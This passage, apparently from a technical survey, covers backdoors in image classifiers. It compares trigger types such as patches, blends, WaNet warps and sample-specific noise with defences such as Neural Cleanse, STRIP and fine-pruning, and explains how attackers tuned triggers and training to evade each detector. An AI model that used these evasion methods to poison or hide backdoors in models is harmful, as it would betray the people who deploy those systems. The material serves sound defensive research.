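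The low attack success rates may be misleading, because a model that never gives the target label also has a success rate of zero. This happened on CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, where removing the direction of TrojanNN, another patch attack, reduced the share of clean target-class images that the model recognised from 90% to zero. For WaNet, which bends the image slightly, the share fell from 75% to 14%. Losing one class out of 100 lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the damage is hard to see in the average. The damage was much smaller on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poison, where the model with TrojanNN still recognised 88% of the target class, compared with 92% before.

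Accuracy on triggered images can't rule out this explanation either, because a model that can no longer predict the target label will predict its next most likely class, which is often the correct one. So in some of these models, r may represent the target class as much as the trigger. The risk is greatest in late layers, where the network has already converted the trigger into a prediction. Any successful trigger moves images towards the target class there, so subtracting the averages will find a direction whatever the mechanism was.

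The BadNets patch on CIFAR-100 gives clearer evidence, although the attack worked only 78.7% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate, so this model isn't among the 33. Removing the patch's direction raised accuracy on patched images from 18.7% to 80.7%, about the same as on clean images, and the model still recognised 70% of target-class images.

### When the trigger reaches the answer

Karayalçin and colleagues also steered one layer at a time. Steering only the extra token that collects information for the final answer had almost no effect in the early layers. Its success then rose sharply over two or three layers, which suggests that information about the trigger reaches the token in those layers.

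Information about the patch and the blended pattern appeared in relatively late layers. Each token in a blended image contains a different piece of Hello Kitty, so the network has to detect different pieces in different places before it can combine them. Information about WaNet and two other faint triggers, SSBA and BPP, appeared earlier. SSBA adds noise computed separately for each image, and BPP reduces the number of colour levels. All three triggers leave small traces across the picture that the network can detect in each token separately. For SSBA, the information began to rise around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets.

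Steering every token at once, by contrast, worked from the earliest layers for fixed triggers. But this version of r contains a separate shift for each token, not one direction shared across the image, so adding it in the first layers is almost the same as adding the trigger to the image. Its success there is therefore weak evidence about how the network processes the trigger. For triggers that vary from image to image, the fixed shift worked less well in early layers. Two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, behaved similarly with the patch and WaNet.

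Calculating r requires the trigger, which the owner of a suspicious model doesn't have, so the method is useful for diagnosis but not as a defence. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried a test that needs only the weights. It looks for a class whose last-layer weights line up unusually well with those of early layers. The test detected WaNet and BPP easily, was borderline for SSBA and failed on TrojanNN.

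### Can other patterns open the same backdoor?

If a backdoor is a direction inside the network, the attacker's trigger may be only one of many patterns that move an image's activations along it. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested this on two convolutional networks. They first moved the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images gradually along the backdoor direction of a BadNets patch. The average probability of the target label rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the shift the trigger normally causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

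They then searched for changes to the image itself that would have the same effect. For each image, the search looks for a version x′ that maximises

log P(t, given x′) + β h(x′) · r

The first term rewards the target label, the second rewards movement along r, and β sets the balance between them. In the main tests, no colour value could change by more than 32 levels out of 255.

Abad, Franch and colleagues report that these "alternative triggers" still succeed more than 90% of the time after a defence has made the original trigger useless. Their detailed results for two published repair methods show lower rates. After BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers worked 9 to 21% of the time and the alternatives 74 to 87%. After NAD, which makes the network's internal responses match those of a clean one, the originals worked 8 to 10% of the time and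 the alternatives 63 to 85%. Rates were higher when they trained networks to classify images with alternative triggers correctly and then searched for new ones. On CIFAR-10, the new triggers worked at least 95% of the time for three of the four attacks.

These may be ordinary adversarial examples, since the search computes a new change for every image and such searches fool normal networks too. The paper's definition of a "backdoor region" doesn't help distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example. The paper first defines the region as a set of activations associated with the target label, but later as everything the network classifies as the target. By the later definition, even a clean network has a backdoor region for every class, and the region for birds includes ordinary bird photographs.

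The search's second term was meant to deal with this by forcing the change to use the backdoor. But an ordinary targeted adversarial attack, without that term, did at least as well in all 12 comparisons on ResNet-18 at the same limit of 32 levels. Abad, Franch and colleagues conclude that both searches reach the same large region. However, they measured r in the last layer before the classifier, so the result fits just as well with r pointing towards the target class in general.

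What would settle the matter is the same search on networks that nobody poisoned. Abad, Franch and colleagues only put the original triggers on clean networks, which gave the target label at about the rate of chance. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a closer control for a similar attack. They searched for one small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on many images. The table compares clean networks with networks that had a backdoor and then went through a defence, in per cent:

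| Network and dataset | Success on clean networks | Success on defended networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |
| Average | 61.7 | 79.3 |

On CIFAR-10, an 80% success rate after a defence is little evidence that the backdoor survived, because the search can reach that rate on a clean network. But the defended networks were easier to attack than clean ones in all four settings, so some effect of the poisoning probably remained.

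Zhu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on adversarial searches. They identified the neurons that had reacted most to the trigger and compared their responses before and after a defence, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the undefended one scores 1. The scores often stayed high even when the trigger had almost stopped working. A defence that resets the last layer had one of the highest scores. Resetting that layer can break the link to the target label while leaving the trigger detector in place. Networks with higher scores were usually easier to attack again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also warns that a low attack success rate doesn't mean the features are gone, and describes an attack that reactivates them using only queries to the model.

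The strongest evidence for alternative triggers comes from attacks that use fixed patches. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made a poisoned classifier less sensitive to noise, then computed large adversarial changes to a few images. The changed images contained patches of unusual colour that a person could crop out and use as triggers. In one five-class test, such a patch succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's original trigger. In a user study, participants who had never worked on backdoors made patches that succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. Each patch works on many images, and the clean classifiers provide a proper control, but only five people used the method and it covers only patch triggers. The new patches also often had the colours of the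 original trigger, so some may have been rough copies of it.

Clean networks can have natural triggers too, like the patch that made one network mistake hummingbirds for juncos. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models trained on unpoisoned data and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made a normal ImageNet classifier assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the same wrong class. Their search optimised the pattern directly, while the participants in the user study had to spot one by eye. So an effective patch doesn't prove that somebody poisoned the model, but a patch that a person can find easily is much more suspicious.

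Whether adversarial examples use the backdoor seems to depend on the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues made adversarial examples for their transformers, with changes of at most 8 levels and no chosen target, and compared the resulting shift in activations with r. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated. These are averages at layer 6 for CIFAR-100 with 10% poison:

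| Trigger | Images that ended in the target class | Images that ended in another class |
|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| WaNet | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| BadNets patch | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Adversarial examples that reached the target class had moved along the backdoor direction for BPP and WaNet but not for the patch, probably because such small changes can't imitate a bright square. The comparison with images that ended in other classes makes this more convincing than the success rates alone. But only about 4% of the WaNet images reached the target class, compared with 41% for BPP, so the backdoor wasn't always the easiest way to cause a misclassification.

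### Two groups in one class

Defenders had noticed a related trace years earlier, one that can be found without knowing the trigger. After a dirty-label attack, the training images labelled "bird" include both real birds and trucks with the trigger. The network classifies both as birds using different features, and their activations in late layers often form two separate groups, an effect called latent separation.

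Two detection methods from 2018 look for these groups in the training data. Activation clustering splits the activations for each label into two clusters and checks whether one looks like a separate, poisoned group. Spectral signatures subtracts the average for the label, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and flags the images furthest along it. For example, suppose 95 birds lie at 0 along some direction and five triggered trucks with the same label lie at 5. The average is 0.25, so the squared distance from it is about 0.06 for each bird and 22.6 for each truck.

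Real birds vary too, so this only works if the trigger moves images further than their natural variation does. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues confirmed that the separation appears with many attacks, then designed attacks to suppress it. They added cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These bring the two groups closer together but also weaken the attack. To compensate, they varied the trigger among the poisoned images and used a stronger one at test time. The resulting attacks stayed effective and got past detectors that rely on separation.

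The activations of triggered and clean images can also fail to separate when the attacker has done nothing to hide the difference. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, plotted late-layer activations from several backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Images with the blended trigger formed their own group in a ResNet-18 but not in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. This suggests that separation depends on the network as well as the trigger, although such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances.

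Yu and colleagues then looked at the last layer, which gives class k the score wₖ · h + bₖ. If the trigger shifts the activations by δ, the target's lead over class j changes by

(w_t − w_j) · δ

Training can make this larger by increasing the target's weights along δ. It can also raise the constant b_t, as it did in the ResNet-18 with the blended pattern. Because b_t is the same for every image, it can't distinguish triggered images from clean ones, but it can help a small shift move an image across the boundary. A detector that looked for unusual values in these weights and constants identified 97% of more than 5,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged about 1% of clean ones. The last layer therefore often shows signs of a backdoor even when the activations don't form separate groups, though the part that detects the trigger may be much earlier in the network.

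### Is one direction enough?

The simplest case is a linear classifier. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that a single poisoned example is guaranteed to plant a backdoor in such a classifier if the example is strong enough and lies along a direction in which clean data have no component. The backdoor is then the classifier's weight along that direction, and setting that weight to zero removes the backdoor completely.

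Deep networks seem to come close to storing a backdoor in a single direction, even when the trigger is more complex than a simple patch. In the transformer tests, removing one direction also disabled triggers that bend the image, reduce its colours or differ from one image to the next. The exception was a fixed cartoon, which still worked on CIFAR-100 after the removal. The network may detect parts of the cartoon with different features, so that removing their average leaves some of them working. But the removal did disable the same cartoon on CIFAR-10, and nobody has shown what was different on CIFAR-100.

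The rule the network learned probably matters more than how complicated the trigger looks. Karayalçin and colleagues and Abad, Franch and colleagues studied only backdoors that send every triggered image to one class. A fixed shift in the last hidden layer can't produce the all-to-all BadNets attack, because it only adds a fixed amount to each class score, and the inequality for that attack ruled this out. A direction in an earlier layer could still encode the trigger's presence, but later layers would have to combine that information with the digit. Neither team tested clean-label attacks such as the ramp and the sinusoid. In those attacks, the trigger appears only on training images of the target class, so a direction for the trigger may be even harder to distinguish from one for the class.

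## How did defences and later triggers shape each other?

Defenders don't know the trigger, so early defences relied on guesses about it, mostly based on the BadNets patch. This patch is small, looks the same on every image, stays in one place and can activate neurons that are largely inactive on clean images. Defenders built a method around each of these properties, and attackers then designed triggers that lacked them.

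### Searching for the smallest pattern

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut to a particular class. If that class is "bird", a small patch is enough to make the network classify any picture as a bird, whereas a clean network would require changing much more of the image. The defender needs the trained network and some clean images, but not the poisoned training data.

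For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ, and combines them with a clean image x:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The mask has one value per pixel, from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). The search minimises

L(x′, t, θ) + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The first term rewards changes that make the network output t, and the second keeps the changed area small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as t.

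The defender then checks whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the others. Suppose five classes need masks of size 12, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, the distances from it are 78, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median of those distances is 10. The anomaly index of a class is

distance from the median / (1.4826 × median distance)

The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The first class has an index of 78 / 14.8, or 5.3, and the next highest is 1.3. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is unusually small.

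Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had a white square in the corner as the trigger, covering about 1% of the image. The other two came from the TrojanNN paper, whose attack uses a patch designed to activate chosen neurons strongly. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. However, in a face recognition model covering 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 people who were not targets.

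The search recovered the white squares in the right place, but often made them smaller. With TrojanNN, it found patterns quite different from the real trigger. For one trigger covering 3,481 pixels, it found a pattern of about 311 pixels elsewhere in the image that worked just as well. This was an early example of the alternative triggers that later researchers deliberately looked for.

Even an inexact copy of the trigger helped repair the backdoored networks. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images (all of them for one small dataset), added the recovered pattern to a fifth of those, kept the correct labels and retrained each network for one pass. This cut the success rate of the original triggers to 6.7% or less. The same retraining without the pattern left all four white-square backdoors working more than 93% of the time.

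They also tested the limits of their method. It still detected a square of random colours, but it missed a larger white square. On 32 by 32 pixel traffic signs, detection failed when the square was larger than 14 by 14. The limit depends on how large a mask the clean classes need, so it was 39% of the image for the 1,283 faces and 18% for digits. Detection also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoor, because a small mask was no longer unusual.

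*Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that the search can also miss small patches, the kind of attack it was designed for, because it can get stuck on a poor solution. It can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern looked like an airplane and made the model predict "airplane".

### Blends and reflections

Chen and colleagues' blending formula is the Neural Cleanse formula with the same mask value a at every pixel. Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by adding up its mask values. For a 32 by 32 pixel image and a blend ratio of 0.2, the sum is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. A 3 by 3 pixel patch has a size of 9, and the largest square that Wang and colleagues could detect on traffic signs had a size of 196. A faint blend can therefore have a large measured size, which makes it difficult to detect. The search might still find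 a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor, so blends don't necessarily escape detection.

Later attackers used low opacity deliberately. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adjusts its trigger's opacity and reports anomaly indices between 0.09 and 1.76 on six image sets, all below the threshold of 2. The paper suggests that faint triggers are harder for the search to recover.

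*Reflection Backdoor* (2020) made a blended image look like a natural reflection. It uses a physical model of reflections to add a second scene to a small part of the training data, as if the photographs had been taken through a window. The paper reports that the attack was effective on three computer vision tasks and five datasets. The attack combines the blended pattern of earlier work with the approach of clean-label attacks, which leave the original labels unchanged.

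A trigger with a natural explanation can still be easy to see. In the user study for *WaNet*, people who knew how each attack worked mistook only 2.3% of the traffic signs with reflections for genuine images. They also mistook 13.1% of the clean signs for backdoored ones, so the possibility of a reflection made them suspicious of ordinary pictures.

### Bending the image

WaNet doesn't add anything to the image. It moves the existing pixels:

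1. Place a grid of 4 by 4 points over the image and give each point a random horizontal and vertical shift.
2. Scale the shifts so that their average size equals the chosen trigger strength.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Build the new image by taking the colour of each pixel from the shifted position in the original.

The attacker uses the same set of shifts for every image, but the resulting change in colour depends on the picture. Moving pixels changes nothing in an area of uniform sky, but at the edge of a wing it may make a pixel lighter or darker, depending on which side of the edge the new colour comes from. So no single mask and pattern can reproduce these changes on every image.

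Neural Cleanse caught the first version of the warping attack. In that version, the attacker only warped some of the training images and gave them the target label, so the network learned to recognise small traces that the warping left in individual pixels. The defence's search then found a few scattered dots that imitated those traces.

The attacker fixed this by adding a third kind of training image. About 10% of the images had the chosen warp and the target label, 70% were clean, and 20% had a randomly disturbed version of the warp and their correct label. The disturbed images have the same pixel traces, so the network could no longer rely on those traces and had to learn the specific warp. The disturbed images serve much the same purpose as the cover images that other attackers used to reduce latent separation.

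The resulting network gave the target label to 99.55% of warped CIFAR-10 images and classified 94.15% of clean ones correctly. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded 98.78% of the time. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2 on all four datasets. So the warp alone wasn't enough to escape detection, and an attack that leaves out the disturbed images may be much easier to detect.

WaNet follows BadNets in using wrong labels and an attacker who controls the training, and it follows the blended attack in making small changes across the whole picture. Its all-to-all version succeeded 93.36% of the time on CIFAR-10.

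Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* that subtle triggers are less of a threat in the physical world, because distance, angle and lighting can destroy them. Their defence concentrates on patches. It finds the part of an image that most influences the classifier's prediction, then pastes that part onto clean images to see whether the prediction changes for those as well.

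Photographing an image doesn't always destroy a faint trigger. In a test of WaNet, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time on phone photographs of 50 warped images shown on a screen. But the attacker had already warped those images digitally. To fool a camera beside a road, an attacker would have to bend the sign itself in the right way, which is much harder than putting a sticker on it. So Zhou and colleagues are probably right that patches are more practical for attacking real objects.

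Attackers can also change an image's style, such as its overall colours and texture. Wang, Mei and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing trigger searches assume a fixed pixel pattern and fail to detect such attacks.

### Mixing the image with others

A trigger that works on every image should also work on a mixture of two images. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to check each image submitted to the trained model. The defender blends the incoming image with each of N different clean images and runs the network on all the mixtures. If the incoming image is clean, the predictions should vary with the clean image mixed in. If it contains a trigger, the network should keep predicting the target label.

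To measure this, Gao and colleagues use entropy, which is low when the network is sure of its answer:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log₂ yₙₖ

Here yₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k for mixture n. If the network assigns all the probability to one class for every mixture, H is 0. If it always splits the probability equally between two classes, H is 1, and if it always splits it equally among ten, H is 3.3. STRIP flags images with an unusually low H.

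The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each mixture, not whether its predictions agree across mixtures. A network that confidently classified one mixture as a cat and the next as a ship would also get an H of 0. The method works because predictions for mixtures of clean images are usually uncertain.

The defender sets the threshold using clean images, for example so that STRIP rejects 1% of them. In Gao and colleagues' tests with this threshold and 100 mixtures per image, STRIP missed none of the triggered images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but missed 1.85% of the digits with a small square. In one test, ten mixtures were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds an ordinary prediction takes.

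Trigger size matters much less for STRIP than for Neural Cleanse. When Gao and colleagues blended Hello Kitty into entire CIFAR-10 images at a ratio of 0.3, every triggered image still had lower entropy than every clean one. The gap was narrow, with a highest triggered value of 0.0024 and a lowest clean value of 0.0035. For a small patch, the highest triggered value was almost zero and the lowest clean value was 0.029.

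Gao and colleagues concluded that their defence, STRIP, wasn't effective against triggers that work only on images from certain classes. They built a backdoor that made a model classify triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as horses 98.2% of the time on average, but only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. When STRIP mixes a triggered cat image with a ship image, the trigger may stop working. Wang and colleagues handled one simple case on MNIST by running Neural Cleanse separately for each pair of source and target classes, but this multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

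Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about STRIP. This attacker mixed triggered images with clean ones, gave the mixtures random labels and added them to the training data. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered and clean images now had similar entropy. But that entropy was above 3, far higher than in a normal network, so an owner who checked it on clean images could tell that something was wrong.

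That attacker had made the network unsure about all mixtures, which was easy to notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) retrained the network with extra loss terms that made the entropy of triggered images match that of clean ones, so a threshold on entropy couldn't separate them. This attacker has to control the training, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who can only contribute images.

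### A different trigger for every image

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both need a trigger that carries over from one image to another. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, removed this property. They trained a second network, the generator g, to produce a separate trigger g(x) for each image x. The attacker trains the generator together with the classifier on three kinds of images:

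- An image with its own trigger gets the target label (10% of the time).
- An image with a trigger made for another image gets its correct label (10%).
- A clean image gets its correct label (80%).

The generator could still cheat by making nearly the same trigger each time. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran added a penalty for every pair of images x and x′:

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The penalty is large if two different images get similar triggers.

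In their tests, both additions mattered. Without the second kind of training image, a trigger made for one picture also worked on others, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor with an index of 9.43. Without the penalty, the generator made the same pattern for every image, so the training data gave the same triggered picture two different labels and the classifier learned nothing.

With both in place, the attack succeeded 99.32% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.84% on traffic signs. When an image carried another image's trigger, the classifier gave the correct label 88% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 97% on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse found no unusually small pattern because none worked on all images. STRIP failed because mixing another picture into an image changes its content, so the trigger no longer matches it.

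The attack also survived blurring, which had disabled the checkerboard. A small blur left the success rate at 99.6% and cut clean accuracy to 69%. But the triggers are visible, and Nguyen and Tran describe them as unnatural. Like BadNets, the attack replaces pixels, uses wrong labels and needs control of training.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) achieved something similar by changing only the training data. An encoder network hides a short text in an image as faint noise, a form of steganography, and a decoder network learns to read it back. The same text produces different noise in different images. The attacker adds this noise to some of the training images and gives them the target label, and the victim trains the classifier in the usual way. This trigger is called SSBA in the transformer experiments.

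With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without poison. Poisoning 2% gave a success rate above 95%. An encoder trained on faces worked almost as well on ImageNet, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's data to prepare the trigger. Like the blended pattern, the trigger covers the whole picture, and the attacker mislabels the poisoned images. It is less faint than its name suggests, changing pixel values by up to about 83 levels out of 255.

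Li, Li and colleagues found that their attack resisted Neural Cleanse and STRIP better than a patch did, and attributed this to the trigger varying from image to image. Another of their experiments casts doubt on that explanation. When they gave each test image the noise computed for a different image, the success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet, as expected if each trigger works only on its own image, but it was still 98.1% on a set of faces.

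For faces, the triggers were almost interchangeable, so variation can't have protected the attack. A simpler explanation may be that the noise covers the whole image, so Neural Cleanse needs a large mask, and that STRIP makes the noise too weak to work when it mixes in a second picture. Nobody has separated these effects by testing a fixed noise pattern of the same strength.

### Moving the trigger

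Because a patch can stop working when it moves by a few pixels, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) proposes a simple defence. The defender either mirrors each incoming image or shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at random on a black background of the original size. The defence needs no clean images or access to the weights, so it works even if the user can only send images to somebody else's model.

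Attackers can counter this defence with the same random mirroring and shrinking during training that made the patch work in photographs. On a ResNet-34, shrinking images by four pixels reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch from 100% to 1.5%, but had no effect on a patch trained this way. The same training raised the label-consistent attack's success rate after shrinking from 4.8% to 98.7%.

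This test favoured the attacker, who used the same kinds of change as the defender and the same maximum shrinkage. A defender could choose a change the attacker hadn't prepared for.

### Quiet neurons

Liu and colleagues designed fine-pruning with an informed attacker in mind. Such an attacker can defeat the deletion of quiet neurons by moving the backdoor into neurons that ordinary images also activate. Retraining on clean images has the opposite weakness, because it tends to change the weights of trigger neurons very little if those neurons are quiet on clean images.

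Fine-pruning first deletes the neurons that respond least to clean images, then retrains the rest on clean images. If the backdoor uses separate neurons, the first step removes them. If it shares neurons with ordinary features, retraining changes the shared weights and can disrupt it.

Later triggers made deleting neurons less useful as a defence. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate, however many neurons the testers deleted. The attack with the sample-specific trigger still succeeded more than 95% of the time after testers deleted 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, while the success rate of a patch fell sharply. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few separate neurons for a simple fixed pattern, but more for noise that varies.

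The tests on these three attacks measure the effect of removing more and more neurons, so it isn't clear how much the retraining step would have helped. Li, Zhai and colleagues left retraining out of their own comparison because even one pass could bring back a deleted backdoor.

Even a patch trigger may activate more neurons than the backdoor needs. In the networks Wang and colleagues studied, the 1% of neurons that responded most to the trigger were enough to make the backdoor work when all the others in the same layer were switched off. Yet they had to delete about 30% of the neurons in the traffic-sign network before the attack stopped working. Other neurons could take over, so deleting a few neurons that respond to the trigger may not help.

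Zhou and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is hidden in a different place, the batch normalisation layers, which many networks use to rescale the outputs of other layers to a standard range. They repaired backdoored networks by changing only the parameters of these layers. But most features in such networks pass through a batch normalisation layer, so changing it can block a backdoor whose trigger detector is somewhere else.

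### Defences on the same networks

Li, Zhai and colleagues compared five defences against three attacks on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages for a ResNet-34. "Success" means the attack success rate and "clean" means clean accuracy.

| Defence | Patch: success | Patch: clean | Faint patch: success | Faint patch: clean | Label-consistent: success | Label-consistent: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
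| None | 100 | 94.1 | 100 | 93.1 | 98.7 | 93.1 |
| Pruning only | 0 | 92.1 | 0.3 | 91.9 | 18.9 | 92.0 |
| Neural Cleanse, with repair | 0.7 | 91.4 | 0.5 | 91.4 | 1.4 | 91.2 |
| Auto-encoder | 2.7 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 87.2 | 2.1 | 88.4 |
| Mirroring | 0.8 | 93.6 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 98.8 | 92.3 |
| Shrinking by four pixels | 1.5 | 91.4 | 1.8 | 90.6 | 4.8 | 89.9 |

The auto-encoder network compresses each image and rebuilds it before classification, which tends to lose small details such as a trigger. Mirroring images fails against the label-consistent attack because the attack's trigger is symmetrical.

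Almost all the defences in this table work, largely because of the choice of triggers. All three triggers are small patterns that look the same and sit in the same place on every image, which fits the assumptions behind the defences. Li, Zhai and colleagues call the second attack "blended", but it uses a 3 by 3 patch at 20% opacity rather than a cartoon over the whole image. The results therefore don't show whether the defences work against the whole-image blends, warps and varying triggers that caused problems elsewhere.

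The loss in accuracy also depends on the network, so a defence that looks harmless on one may lower accuracy too much on another. On a VGG-19, an older convolutional design, pruning cut clean accuracy under the label-consistent attack from 91.3% to 72.6%, compared with a loss of about one point on the ResNet-34. Repairing the VGG-19 with Neural Cleanse lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 83.3% for the ordinary patch, but by only one point for the faint one.

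### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Neural Cleanse to test new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes a backdoor in pretrained encoders, runs the search for up to 300 steps per class and then compares the mask sizes as before. It also adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours compact patterns over scattered ones and so slightly strengthens the original assumption about patches. Passing this test shows only that the search found no unusually small mask, and a different kind of detector might still catch the attack.

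Testing defences mostly on the patch and the blended pattern has a similar drawback, because a defence that stops both could still rely on the trigger being the same in every image. BackdoorBench makes this easier to check by letting researchers test a new defence against many kinds of triggers under the same conditions.

Some newer detectors examine the weights of the finished model without guessing what the trigger looks like. The last-layer test from Yu and colleagues, for example, avoids the separate search for every class that Neural Cleanse requires. Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours to search all 1,283 classes of the face recognition model, and Wang and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for larger models. They cut the 1,283-class search to 1.3 hours by stopping early on most classes.

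Attacks that other tests miss can be easy to detect from a model's weights, and vice versa. The weight test that Karayalçin and colleagues tried on vision transformers detected WaNet easily but failed on TrojanNN, while Neural Cleanse missed WaNet but detected both of the TrojanNN models it was tried on. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an owner would do better to use both kinds of test than to choose one.

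Weight-based tests also depend on an assumption, that the backdoor leaves an unusual mark in particular layers. An attacker who trains the model could add a penalty for such marks, as earlier attackers added loss terms to evade STRIP. Someone who can only contribute images has much less control over the final weights, so these detectors may work better against poisoned data than against a dishonest model supplier.

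Two of the older defences, STRIP and the Neural Cleanse search, can run on vision transformers without changes. STRIP needs only the network's outputs, and the Neural Cleanse search needs only to calculate how changes to the image affect those outputs. Fine-pruning was designed to delete neurons from the last convolutional layer, which a standard vision transformer doesn't have, so a defender first has to decide what to delete instead.

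## Does a backdoor in a pretrained model reach the systems built on it?

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a user retrains part of a downloaded network. They adapted their backdoored US road-sign network to Swedish signs by keeping the convolutional layers, enlarging the last layer from three classes to five, and retraining all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. They did the same with a US network without a backdoor.

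They then tried to strengthen the attack. Before the retraining, they multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that had responded only to the sticker. The table gives accuracy on Swedish signs in per cent:

| US network used as the starting point | Clean signs | Signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, weights multiplied by 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
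| Backdoored, weights multiplied by 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

Without any strengthening of the backdoor, the sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the clean network's by 2.5, so about 11 points of the drop came from the backdoor. The backdoored network was also slightly more accurate on clean signs, so an ordinary test would not have exposed it.

Gu and colleagues report that multiplying the weights by 20 causes a 25% drop in accuracy on triggered images. This matches the gap between the honest and strengthened networks on signs with the sticker (70.2 − 45.1 = 25.1 points). Within the strengthened network, the sticker lowers accuracy by 23.2 points. They also report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but the strengthened network is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 below the unstrengthened one.

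These figures measure how much accuracy the sticker removes, not whether the attacker can choose the predicted class. The retraining images did not contain the sticker, so the new layers did not learn to link it to a particular Swedish class. The trigger neurons were probably almost inactive on clean Swedish signs, which would leave the weights connecting them to the new layers close to their random starting values. When the sticker activates these neurons, they disrupt the prediction without pushing it towards a class the attacker chose.

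### A class the user adds later

An attacker who can guess one of the user's future classes can do better. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, tied the trigger to the features of that class instead of a label. Suppose the published network recognises celebrities, and the attacker expects a company to adapt it to recognise its staff. To impersonate one employee, the attacker:

1. Collects photographs of the employee and of other people, and retrains the network to recognise them.
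2. Picks a layer and searches for a pattern, confined to a small square, that makes this layer's output for any face resemble its output for the employee.
3. Trains the network to bring the two outputs even closer while still classifying clean images correctly.
4. Puts the original last layer back, so the employee is no longer among the classes.
5. Publishes the network and recommends keeping the layers up to that point fixed, which is common advice for pretrained networks.

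The company's finished network is g(h(x)), where h is the fixed part and g is the part the company trains. The attacker has made h(T(x)) almost equal to h(e), where e is a photograph of the employee, so whatever g the company trains will usually give T(x) and e the same answer. The company trains g to label e with the employee's name, so T(x) usually gets that name too, and the company completes the backdoor using only clean data. The VGG-Face experiment by Chen and colleagues did the reverse, with clean fixed layers and a new layer trained on poisoned images.

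Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. Their triggers covered 4% of the image. All figures are percentages, and the accuracy figures come from the attack with several target images:

| User's task | Success with 3 to 50 target images | Success with one target image | Clean accuracy, honest starting network | Clean accuracy, backdoored starting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6 | 46.6 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
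| US traffic signs | 100 | 70.1 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| Faces | 100 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 91.8 |
| Irises | 100 | 78.6 | 90.4 | 90.8 |

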